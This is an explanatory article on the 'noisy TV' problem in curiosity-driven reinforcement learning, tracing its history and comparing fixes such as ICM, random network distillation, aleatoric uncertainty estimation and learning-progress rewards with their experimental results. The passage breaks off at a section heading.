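# The noisy TV problem: why agents rewarded for surprise get stuck on random noise

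## The thought experiment and its origin, 1991 to 2010

The noisy TV problem is a way artificial curiosity can fail. In the usual telling, an agent (a program that chooses actions and learns from what follows) explores a maze and earns a reward whenever it fails to predict what it sees next. A television on one wall of the maze shows random static. However long the agent watches, it cannot predict the next frame, so every frame brings more reward. An agent built to maximize this reward may stop at the screen and leave the rest of the maze unexplored.

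In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward usually comes from the task, such as points in a game or a single reward for reaching the exit of a maze. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) calls this extrinsic reward. It is often sparse. An agent that begins by moving at random through a large maze may never reach the exit, and until it does, it gets no reward that would distinguish good moves from bad ones. Designers therefore add intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, to make it explore. Some systems use a novelty bonus, which rewards observations unlike those the agent has met before. The agent in the story is instead rewarded for errors in its own predictions.

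An agent rewarded for surprise needs a world model, a component that learns to predict what the agent will observe after an action. Prediction error is the gap between the prediction and the observation. The error is large in places the agent has seldom visited, because the model is poor there, and this draws the agent to them. As the model learns from these visits, the error and the reward shrink, and the agent moves on. This relies on the error going away with experience.

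*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) separates epistemic uncertainty, or reducible uncertainty, from aleatoric uncertainty, or irreducible noise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of data and shrinks with more experience, while aleatoric uncertainty lies in the environment and remains even with infinite data. An unexplored corridor has a lot of reducible uncertainty, whereas static is nearly all noise. A reward for prediction error does not distinguish between the two kinds.

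### Why a perfect model still earns the reward

Information theory makes the argument exact. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* defines the surprisal of an event as −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave the event beforehand. An event the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0 bits, and the result of a fair coin flip has a surprisal of 1 bit. Entropy is the average surprisal of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Burda and colleagues point out that where transitions are random, even a curious agent with a perfect model receives an expected reward equal to the transition's entropy, so it will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy.

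Suppose the agent finds a remote control that switches a TV to one of eight equally likely channels. A perfect model gives each channel a probability of 1/8, so the agent receives a reward of log₂ 8 = 3 bits for every press, however many times it presses, but it receives no reward in a corridor that it has fully learned.

An agent with an imperfect model earns more than the entropy. If the model at first assigned equal probability to sixteen channels, eight of which do not exist, the agent would earn 4 bits per press, falling to 3 once the model had learned the real line-up. In general, expected surprisal equals the entropy of the true outcomes plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Training can reduce the divergence to zero, but it cannot reduce the entropy.

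### One room and one pixel

Burda and colleagues, like many others, use squared error instead of surprisal. The two are equal, up to constants, if the model's prediction is a normal distribution with fixed variance. Agents rewarded for either one can get stuck on random noise.

If an agent's reward is its squared prediction error, a room where that error starts at 1 and halves on each visit gives it 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and never more than 2 in total. A single pixel that shows 0 or 1 on the flip of a fair coin keeps giving reward. The best guess is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the agent earns 0.25 at every step. After eight steps, the total reward from the pixel is higher than the total from eight visits to the room.

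| Steps spent there | Error reward, room | Error reward, pixel | Progress reward, room | Progress reward, pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.25 | 0.500 | at most 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.00 | 0.938 | at most 0.25 |
| 8 | 1.992 | 2.00 | 0.996 | at most 0.25 |
| 100 | 2.000 | 25.00 | 1.000 | at most 0.25 |

A new room in the maze is worth 1 on the first visit, four times what the pixel yields per step. But if the agent has to walk more than four steps to get there through familiar corridor, where it earns nothing, its average for the trip falls below 0.25 per step, and it does better by staying where it is. A real screen also has many pixels. In the grid world of *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), every cell in one half shows 200 coin-flip pixels, redrawn on each visit. No training can bring the typical error there below about 7.07 (the square root of 200, times 0.5), or 50 when squared.

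The last two columns of the table show a different reward, learning progress, which is the decrease in the error. The room now yields 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of 1. If the model's first guess for the pixel is 0, its expected squared error is 0.5. Once the guess reaches 0.5, the error stays at 0.25, so the agent earns a total of 0.25 from the pixel. In any place, the agent can earn at most the amount of error that learning removes there.

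### Which television

The story leaves open what sort of television hangs on the wall, and later results turn on the details.

Whether a noisy TV traps an agent can depend on how many different images it shows. If a screen flips at random among eight fixed pictures, an agent rewarded for surprisal keeps earning 3 bits per flip, but a novelty bonus wears off as the pictures become familiar. Static, by contrast, is new in every frame. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that a curiosity reward may be safe from a television that flips between a few preset images and still hold the agent forever in front of one that shows an infinite set of new ones. The experiment in *Beyond Surprise* (2023) uses the endless kind, showing the agent a newly sampled image of white noise whenever it chooses to watch.

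Versions of the problem also differ in what triggers the noise. The television may already be on when the agent arrives, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* calls state noise, or the agent may switch it on with a remote, which makes the noise action-triggered. A method that ignores whatever the agent cannot influence will filter out a television that runs by itself, but this rule does not exclude noise the agent triggers with the remote.

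An agent can also get stuck on a screen that shows nothing truly random. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, a model too simple for its task, or a partial view of the environment can have the same effect. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, uses the digits of pi to show the limits of statistical learners. A short program can compute all the digits, yet a simple statistical learner that sees only the last few does no better than guessing at the next. If a television displayed them, an agent with such a learner would earn about 3.3 bits per digit for as long as it watched. A stronger learner could find the rule, so whether prediction error is irreducible depends partly on the learner. A reward for learning progress would rightly steer the weak learner away from coin flips, but it would also steer it away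 from pi.

### Schmidhuber's diagnosis

Schmidhuber described the problem in 1991, without the television, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*. He starts from a scheme of his own that rewards the controller, the part of the system that picks actions, whenever the world model's expectations don't match reality. As the model improved, the controller would get "bored" and turn to parts of the world that were still unpredictable. But in an environment with chance in it, the controller will focus on whatever is "inherently unpredictable", because the model keeps making errors there and the controller keeps collecting reward, even though the model has no prospect of improving. A milder problem is that some parts of the world follow rules that are merely hard to learn, and the system needs some estimate of difficulty so that it can begin with the easy ones. In both cases, he argues, the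 system has to learn something about the effects of its own further learning.

His remedy adds a "confidence module" that receives the same input as the world model and learns to predict the size of the model's error. After each action, both modules update on what the agent has just observed. The system then subtracts the confidence module's error prediction after the update from its prediction before the update, and adds the difference to any extrinsic reward. The agent learns to maximize this total through Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation.

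The reward is positive when the expected error falls and negative when it rises. In front of static, the expected error fluctuates, so gains and losses cancel. If only the gains counted, static would become rewarding again. Schmidhuber also describes a variant in which another network learns the average change that training makes to the model's output, and the reward is the size of that average. Static pushes the output one way and then the other, so the average stays near zero.

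He reports one test. An agent moved about a two-dimensional world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic, and the model had to predict them. The score was the model's summed squared error on the deterministic reactions only, since no model could get better at predicting the random ones. Under the new reward, this error fell up to 10 times faster than under random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where the model could still improve. That is decent evidence that seeking learning progress beats random exploration in a toy world. But the paper reports no run of the older, error-seeking controller in the same world, so it argues that such a controller would get stuck on noise without showing it happen.

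In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), Schmidhuber dates the reward for errors to 1990 and the reward for improvements to 1991. He says that the older scheme "implicitly and optimistically" treated high error as a sign that the model would improve. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006), he adds that this is generally untrue even in deterministic worlds, because predictors and their learning algorithms have limits. He also puts both rewards into one framework, which tests the model on the same recorded history before and after it learns. The 1991 principle rewards the difference between the two results, whereas the 1990 scheme in effect used only the old model's latest error.

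Testing on the same data is important. In 2004, Oudeyer and Kaplan found in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* that a robot which just compares its recent errors with slightly earlier ones registers "progress" each time it stops bumping around at random and stares at a wall. They therefore compared errors only between similar situations. Their simulated robot then spent its time first on a sound that made a toy jump to it, which was easy to predict, and next on a sound that froze the toy, where the distance to the toy depended on the robot's own wheels. It spent as little time as possible on the sound that made the toy move randomly.

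Schmidhuber's own, stricter standard was to test the model on everything the agent had seen. He conceded in 2006 that no implementation had yet met it. The computation this test requires grows with every step the agent takes. Practical systems have had to estimate progress from a small sample of experience, and modern methods differ largely in how they make that estimate.

### White noise, darkness and boxes

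Schmidhuber (2007) introduced the screen of white noise in a lecture, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, which recasts the world model as a compressor, a program that finds regularities in the agent's history and uses them to store it in fewer bits. An agent rewarded for predictability would stay in the dark, where its history compresses almost to nothing and it learns nothing. An agent rewarded for unpredictability would sit in front of the screen, where it receives a great deal of information in the technical sense but can't compress any of it, so it also learns nothing. Schmidhuber proposes rewarding improvement in compression instead, which is zero in both cases.

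Schmidhuber's 2010 review gives a simpler example, a world where each red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn and each blue box holds a generator of white noise. He observes that a controller rewarded for learning progress need only learn one simple policy, which is to open the next unopened red box. The agent can use color to predict where it will learn next, so the reward can lead it to boxes it has never opened as well as back to places where it has already made progress.

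The review also describes a reward from 1995 that is related to learning progress. It rewards information gain, which is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about its world. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, used the same kind of measure in 2005 to predict where people look while they watch video. They note that a shower of randomly colored pixels keeps exciting simple visual detectors but rapidly stops being surprising, because it no longer changes the viewer's beliefs. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* credits them with a "snow-screen paradox", which uses a television showing static to distinguish surprisal from surprise in the sense of changed beliefs. The paradox closely resembles the noisy TV problem, except that it involves a human viewer and no reward.

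### The name

It is unclear who first used the term "noisy TV". When Burda and colleagues put a television into a simulated maze in August 2018, they already described the noisy-TV problem as "a common thought experiment", without giving a source. That October, Google Research's *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* referred to it as the name Burda and colleagues use. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem and its first proposed solution to Schmidhuber's work of 1991. The slides with which Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) presented the same research also credit him with the phrase "Noisy TVs". However, the 1991 paper doesn't mention a television, and the 2007 lecture doesn't call its screen a noisy TV. People may have used the phrase in conversation before it appeared in print, but the earliest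 known use is from August 2018.

The problem has had other names. The same slides give "stochastic traps" as the term used by Shyam and colleagues, and *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) takes the name "couch-potato" issue from a 2018 paper by Savinov and colleagues.

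## The maze with a television and random network distillation, 2017 to 2018

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) returned to the reward for prediction error that Schmidhuber had criticized. They cite his remedy, learning progress, but write that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. Instead, they tried to make the prediction-error reward ignore noise by changing what the world model has to predict.

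Their example is an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will be in the next image, so it stays curious about the leaves, although they don't affect anything it does. They argue that a good model should cover only what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a vehicle that someone else is driving.

### Guessing the action

Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) trains two models together. The inverse model receives two successive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. It first turns each observation s into 288 numbers, its features φ(s). Training improves these predictions, so the features come to hold whatever helps identify the action, such as whether a wall has moved closer. The leaves don't help, so training doesn't push the features to include them.

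The forward model then predicts the features of the next observation from the current features and the action. The intrinsic reward is the squared error of this prediction, (η/2)‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖², where φ̂ is the prediction and η is a scaling constant.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a maze from VizDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. The agent started 270 steps from the goal, and white noise covered 40% of its view. The ICM agent reached a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels struggled, though it had solved the same maze without the noise.

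The noise in this test ran by itself, and the method does not filter out noise that the agent triggers with a remote control. The inverse model has to detect that the picture changed in order to distinguish a change of channel from a step forward, so the features must carry some information about the picture. The forward model then has to predict the features of a randomly chosen channel.

Burda and colleagues point out that the learned features may also filter out important parts of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect.

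### The television in the maze

Pathak was also one of three lead authors on the large-scale study that put a television in a maze in August 2018. Its agents trained on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and scored well in many games without receiving the score as a reward. Burda and colleagues had not seen agents get stuck on noise in any of the games, so they built the television experiment to show that it could happen.

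The maze had nine rooms. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It began in the room farthest from the goal and received an extrinsic reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, so they had nothing to learn from. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically ended up reaching the goal every time. This worked with inverse-dynamics features, the kind ICM uses, and with random features, which come from a network whose random starting weights never change.

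The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, but when the experiment ran for long enough, the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues do not say how many runs recovered.

The experiment shows that a television under the agent's control can badly delay exploration, but not that it must stop exploration altogether. Some retellings suggest a stronger result. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), for example, write in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* that the agent in this experiment "learns to switch channels forever". Agents that found the goal also earned a reward there, which gave them a reason to leave the screen.

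### Rewarding what is hard to reach

Savinov and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, DeepMind and ETH Zürich, proposed rewarding an agent for observations that take more than a few steps to reach from those in its memory. The memory holds up to 200 observations from the current episode, and the reward doesn't depend on predicting the future.

A neural network estimates what is within reach. It trains on pairs of observations from the agent's own wanderings. Pairs at most five steps apart serve as examples of "reachable", and pairs much farther apart as examples of "not reachable". The network learns to give values near 1 to the former and near 0 to the latter. At each step, the agent compares its current observation with everything in memory and computes the bonus

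b = α(β − C),

where C is the 90th percentile of the network's outputs, α sets the scale, and β is 0.5 when all episodes have the same length. The maximum would be the natural choice for C, but a single faulty comparison could then cancel the bonus. If well over a tenth of the memory is within reach, C is close to 1 and the agent loses about 0.5α. If nothing is within reach, it gains about 0.5α and stores the new observation. An agent that walks in circles therefore starts to lose reward after the first lap.

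Google Research explains that this bonus, like other novelty bonuses, wears off in front of a television with a fixed set of channels because every show is eventually in memory. The paper gives another reason: any new picture is only one button press away from the last one. That argument could also cover endless static, but only if the network learns to treat two unrelated patterns of noise as close together.

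The paper's supplement reports tests of this in randomly generated mazes in DeepMind Lab, a 3D simulator. A screen fills the lower right quarter of the agent's view. In some versions it shows an animal picture, chosen at random from a set of 3, 10 or 30 each time the agent takes a special action. In others it shows static, which changes either at every step or only when the agent takes that action. The table gives the average reward per episode over 30 runs in the harder of two tasks, where each visit to the goal is worth 10. All the agents use PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard learning algorithm.

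| Agent | No screen | 3 pictures | 10 pictures | 30 pictures | Static, every step | Static, on action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no curiosity | 8.6 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| ICM | 11.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Episodic curiosity, network trained in advance | 24.7 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Episodic curiosity, network trained along the way | 40.5 | 20.5 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 26.0 | 12.5 |
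| Oracle | 54.3 | 35.4 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

The oracle receives a bonus for each new patch of floor it visits, based on its true coordinates, so the screen can't earn it one. Its score still falls by about a third. Some of the damage must therefore have a cause other than the bonus. Perhaps the screen blocks part of the view and makes the maze harder to learn.

ICM scores lower than plain PPO in all five noisy versions. Without the screen it scores slightly higher, but the gap is small compared with the variation between runs. Episodic curiosity beats both throughout, but noise affects it too. The variant with the network trained in advance drops from 13.8 with three pictures to 7.4 with thirty, as one would expect if the agent has to get used to each picture separately. The variant trained along the way scores 26.0 when static runs by itself but only 12.5 when the agent triggers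 it.

### Tagging walls

The ICM agent also got stuck in these mazes when they had no screen. DeepMind Lab's standard actions include firing a laser-like gadget that marks the walls. Firing earned nothing in this task, but the ICM agent kept doing it until it ran out of ammunition. Google Research notes that the result of a shot is predictable in theory, but that predicting it takes more knowledge of physics than the agent has. The results are hard for the agent to predict because they are complex rather than random, much like the digits of pi.

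Removing the gadget did not help much. Savinov and colleagues saw the agent linger near walls with varied textures, and they suspect it did so because a small movement close to a wall changes most of the view.

Savinov and colleagues also measured how much of the maze each agent covered without a task reward. ICM scored 72 with the gadget and 87 without it. PPO, which had no reward to learn from, scored 191 and 217, and episodic curiosity scored 475 and 492. In these mazes, rewarding surprise made the agent explore less than giving it no reward at all. The researchers used their own reimplementation of ICM, a competing method, but first checked that it matched the published results in VizDoom.

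### Random network distillation

In October 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues) proposed another answer, random network distillation (RND). RND is a novelty bonus based on prediction error, but the agent no longer predicts what will happen next.

It uses two neural networks. The target network, f, starts with random weights and never changes. It turns any observation into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. The predictor network, f̂, learns to produce the same list from the same observation. After each action, the agent feeds the new observation to both networks and receives the bonus

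iₜ = ‖f̂(sₜ₊₁) − f(sₜ₊₁)‖²,

which is the squared distance between their outputs. The predictor then trains on the observations the agent has collected. Its error falls for observations like these and stays high for unfamiliar ones, so the bonus draws the agent to new places. The agent learns from the sum of this bonus and any extrinsic reward.

The system first rescales each observation, because the target cannot adapt to a particular game's brightness or contrast. It also rescales the bonus, which would otherwise vary greatly between games and during training.

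Suppose a television shows picture A or picture B depending on a coin flip. The RND predictor receives the picture after the flip and only has to compute f(A) or f(B), which never change, whereas an ordinary world model has to predict the next picture before the flip. Once the RND predictor has been trained on both pictures often enough, both give little bonus.

A good enough predictor could learn to copy the target on every possible input, and the bonus would then disappear even in places the agent had never visited. Burda and colleagues tested whether this happens using images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and varying numbers of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples rose, which suggests that ordinary training does not generalize so far that it removes the novelty signal.

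### What a deterministic target removes

The RND paper lists four sources of prediction error:

- Too little training data: the predictor has seen few similar examples.
- Stochasticity: the right answer is partly random.
- Model misspecification: the predictor lacks necessary information or is too simple for the task.
- Learning dynamics: training fails to find the best predictor that the network could represent.

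Of the sources of prediction error, only lack of data is a useful guide to exploration. A deterministic target removes error from stochasticity, since each observation has exactly one right answer. To remove error from misspecification, the designer must also choose a target that the predictor can represent, for instance by giving both networks the same architecture. Burda and colleagues claim to remove only these two sources, and errors from learning dynamics can remain.

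"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tested another prediction task with a deterministic answer. The agent earned a bonus based on the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. This agent did worse than one using RND but better than one with no bonus, so the prediction target doesn't have to come from a random network.

Burda and colleagues acknowledged that learning progress also addresses stochasticity and misspecification. They passed over it because measuring how much a model improves with each new piece of data tends to take a lot of computation, and they wanted a method that could run on many copies of a game at once. Most of their experiments used 128 copies and a total of 1.97 billion frames. RND needs only one forward pass through a network for each batch of experience.

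### Sticky actions in Montezuma's Revenge

Their main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The game itself is deterministic, and the team had expected ordinary curiosity to lead an agent through its rooms, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, the post that announced RND. But their setup added randomness through the controls.

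In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues had recommended "sticky actions" for Atari experiments. At each step, the game has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the last one. This is meant to stop agents from simply memorizing a sequence of moves. One algorithm that memorized moves averaged 6,909 points in the game Asterix without sticky actions and 308 with them, whereas DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

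Sticky actions also turn every doorway in Montezuma's Revenge into a noisy television. In the middle of a room, a repeated action usually just moves the character a little farther. At the edge, it can determine whether the agent sees the same room or the next one, which fills the screen with a different picture. If a single 25% chance determines which room appears, the outcome has an entropy of about 0.81 bits, and no model can reduce that uncertainty.

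To test whether this matters, Burda and colleagues built a second agent that differed from RND only in its prediction task. It predicted the random features of the next observation from the current observation and action. By the end of training, this agent was going back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for plain PPO. The researchers saw similar behavior in Private Eye, where the second agent averaged 33 points and RND averaged 8,666. Two months earlier, the large-scale study had found no such trap in its games, but this comparison showed one in a standard benchmark. Since the two agents were otherwise the same, it is good evidence that the prediction task made the difference.

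RND's best scores came from larger or longer experiments. With 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel, it reached a mean return of about 10,000 over nine runs, and the best of these runs averaged about 14,500. In a smaller but longer experiment, one run out of ten found all 24 rooms of the first level and scored 17,500 in its best game, although the mean for that experiment was 7,570. The average human score is about 4,750, and the best earlier method without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had averaged about 3,700. RND's scores were records in 2018. Later agents also used other kinds of novelty. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) used an episodic memory to encourage an agent to keep revisiting all the states in its environment.

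### The claim of immunity

OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its design choices "make RND immune to the noisy-TV problem". The post lists three sources of prediction error and leaves out learning dynamics. The RND paper doesn't use the word "immune" and makes a narrower claim, that RND removes stochasticity and model misspecification as sources of error.

The paper also never tests RND with a television. Apart from the handwritten digits, all its experiments use Atari games. The post shows an agent stuck in front of a television in a maze, but that agent predicts the next observation and does not use RND.

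The results with sticky actions show that RND can handle randomness that switches the view between familiar screens. Endless static is harder because every frame is new, and the predictor may not have learned the target network's output for it. The resulting error comes from a lack of data, which is the source of error that RND rewards. Whether the bonus fades depends on how well the predictor generalizes from one frame of static to the next, which other researchers later tested.

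Once an RND agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping in between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that because such moments are hard to bring about, they remain rarer in the agent's experience than safer ones.

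## Tests of the fixes against noise, 2019 to 2026

RND's predictor has one right answer to learn for each picture, so a television with eight channels requires it to learn only eight answers. The coin-flip screens in *Curiosity-Critic* have 200 pixels and can show 2²⁰⁰ pictures, which is more than 10⁶⁰, so an agent will practically never see the same one twice. The predictor can't memorize the answers, so it has to copy the target network well enough to be right on frames it has never seen.

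*Beyond Surprise*, by Le and colleagues, suggests that static is hard for RND because the target is a nonlinear network. A few hundred frames would be enough to learn a target that was just a weighted sum of the pixels. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) likewise warns that if the noise is diffuse enough, the predictor may never learn the target well, and the agent may stay stuck.

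### RND in front of endless static

Le and colleagues tested random network distillation (RND) against noise in 2023. Their agent searched a 3D maze for a red box and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. At any step, it could look at a new image of white noise instead of moving. The researchers compared the bonuses at seven moments in an episode, of which two showed noise, three showed ordinary walls and two showed the box. RND's bonuses were highest for the noise. Over 4 million training steps, the RND agent also did worse than a PPO agent with no bonus, which averaged 0.85.

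The remedy adds a memory to RND. The memory learns to reconstruct RND's error, which is a list of numbers, with the help of earlier errors. The worse the reconstruction, the larger the agent's bonus, so a familiar kind of error brings little reward even if it is large. With the memory, RND averaged 0.9. Static still earned the highest bonuses, but they were lower than before. An agent with no bonus already reached the box most of the time, so this maze is a better test of how much a bonus distracts an agent than of how much it helps.

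An agent can also waste time on noise and still do its task. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared RND with an agent that learns to reach a single goal without any reward. That agent moves toward states whose learned representations resemble the goal's. Both agents explored a maze with four rooms. One room added a coordinate to the agent's state that jumped to a random value between 0 and 11 at every step.

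The RND agent spent roughly 2 to 4 times as long in the noisy room as the other agent, even after it had found the goal. But its success rate was 90% without the noise and fell by only about 11% with it, while the other agent's fell by about 8%, from 98%. The RND agent also received an extrinsic reward for reaching the goal, weighted twice as heavily as the bonus, which may have limited the drop.

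Bastankhah and colleagues also divided the state space into 371 cells, about two thirds of which existed only because of the noisy coordinate. The RND agent visited 91% of them and the other agent 36%. They then replaced the noise with a coordinate that the agent could control but didn't need. The RND agent again covered more of the space, 65% against 40%. This suggests that RND draws the agent to anything unfamiliar, even when it is neither random nor relevant to the task.

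*Curiosity-Critic* shows how much RND's behavior depends on its input. In the paper's 900-cell test grid, half the cells each show a fixed picture that a world model can learn, and the other half show static. An RND agent that received the pixels spent 22.3% of its time in the learnable half early in training, but only 1.3% in the last 5,000 of 35,000 steps. Another that received only its row and column spent 52.8% of the last 5,000 steps there. Because there are only 900 positions, its bonus faded everywhere, as it would with a fixed set of channels. This solution works only if the designer knows which part of the input is noise and can leave it out.

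### Predicting the size of the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried to measure the noise and subtract it. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, they describe aleatoric mapping agents (AMAs), whose world model makes two predictions for each pixel of the next observation. The first is the mean μ, its best guess at the value. The second is the variance v, its estimate of the average squared distance between the actual value x and that guess. The intrinsic reward, added up over all pixels, is

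r = (x − μ)² − ηv,

where η sets how strongly the predicted variance counts against the reward. With η at 1, a coin-flip pixel earns nothing once the model has learned its mean of 0.5 and its variance of 0.25. In an unexplored room, the error is large and the model has not yet learned to expect it, so the reward is high.

The model learns both predictions by minimizing, for each pixel,

(x − μ)²/v + λ log v.

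The first term alone would push v toward infinity, and the second prevents this. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero shows that the best v is the average squared error divided by λ. If λ is 1, the predicted variance matches the error. If λ is 10, the variance is a tenth of the error, and most of the reward for noise remains. If λ is 0.1, the variance is ten times too large, and noise earns a negative reward.

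These settings strongly affected the results. In a grid world, an AMA with λ at 0.1 found 100 new states without a television and 92 with one. With λ at 1, it found 85 and 5 respectively. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attributed this to the grid world's sparse observations, which lead the network to predict too little variance. They compensated for any excess by clipping the reward to between 0 and 1. In the video game Mario, raising λ from 1 to 10 cut the distance the agent covered with a television present from 715 to 451. The method therefore needs tuning to the environment, and a designer may not know beforehand what kind of noise the agent will meet.

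### Methods that were thought to be safe

With suitable settings, AMAs kept exploring a noisy grid world where other methods failed. The world had four or six rooms, and one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next view with random values. Agents rewarded for plain prediction error explored little once this action was available. RND also explored poorly with this action available, although it explored well without it.

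Ensemble disagreement, which Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed in 2019, worked despite the noise in the grid world. It trains several world models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. For a coin-flip pixel, all the models should eventually predict 0.5, so the reward disappears.

But ensembles failed in Mario and Space Invaders, where Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action that replaced the next frame with randomly chosen photographs. The agents in these games learned from intrinsic reward alone. RND and ICM also failed, while AMAs kept exploring. The researchers suggest that ensembles and RND can escape such a trap only if it has few different images. When the action in Mario showed random pixels instead of photographs, the ensembles did even worse.

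The researchers also found that the Atari game Bank Heist has a noisy TV built in. The player drives through mazes and robs banks, whose locations change at random whenever the car leaves through the side of the screen. An ICM agent with no extrinsic reward kept driving in and out and dropping dynamite. AMAs avoided this trap. Some of them learned that the police leave drivers who rob no banks alone, and they explored the maze undisturbed for very long episodes, but one of the five runs stopped exploring.

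A more basic weakness of AMAs is that the variance prediction fits whatever error remains, whether it comes from noise or from a pattern the model has yet to learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a clean separation of the two, and that variance estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar observations, which are the ones an exploring agent most needs to judge correctly.

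In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett and colleagues train one network to extract only the unpredictable part of each outcome, without estimating the variance. They give this part to the world model and reward the agent for what the model still gets wrong. For example, someone who bets on a six and loses couldn't have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed one to five, and the loss then follows from the rules. The method achieved record exploration of Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions.

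### The return of learning progress

Burda and colleagues had passed over learning progress in 2018 because it seemed too expensive to compute. Hou, An and Du found a cheaper way to estimate it in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, which they posted in September 2025 and presented at the 2026 ICLR conference. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses two networks. One is a world model, which predicts the next observation and trains at regular intervals. The other is an error model, which learns from a record of recent errors how large an error the world model would have made before its latest training update. The reward is

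r = (predicted earlier error) − (actual current error),

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. Because of the logarithms, a fall in error from 1 to 0.5 earns as much as a fall from 0.1 to 0.05.

LPM's reward is close to Schmidhuber's 1991 design, and static again earns no reward on average. Schmidhuber's reward was the difference between two predictions of the error, whereas LPM compares a prediction of the error with the error the agent just observed.

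A simpler method would keep a copy of the old world model and test it on the new observation. Hou, An and Du prove that the reward from this method can be negative even when the agent has gained information. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that the LPM reward is at least a fixed positive multiple of the information gain and is zero only when the information gain is zero. They call the LPM reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but this lower bound doesn't guarantee that a higher reward means more information.

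The first test compared LPM with AMAs on pairs of handwritten digits. A zero always led to the same zero, while a one led to a random digit from two to nine. The LPM reward for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 training steps. AMAs needed about 400, and until then they rewarded the two kinds differently, so an agent could have favored the random pairs.

The second test was a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 states, which agents explored without extrinsic reward. With a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room, LPM agents visited 1,434 states on average. In a version where standing idle displayed a random photograph, they visited 1,340. Both were the best results in their setting. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states did slightly better than LPM, with 1,276.

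The third test used MountainCar, a simple control task in which a car moves around a valley. The researchers added an action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
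| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced LPM's coverage the least, but ensembles and ICM covered more without noise. With noise, LPM's lead over ensembles was smaller than the standard deviation across LPM's runs, which was 14.6 percentage points. RND and AMAs covered less than half the range even without noise, so this test is weak evidence of what they can do at their best.

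LPM also did well in Atari games with a similar source of noise. Its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. In Montezuma's Revenge without added noise, it began to score within 20 million steps, whereas the researchers' RND agent needed 50 million.

### A critic for the error that will remain

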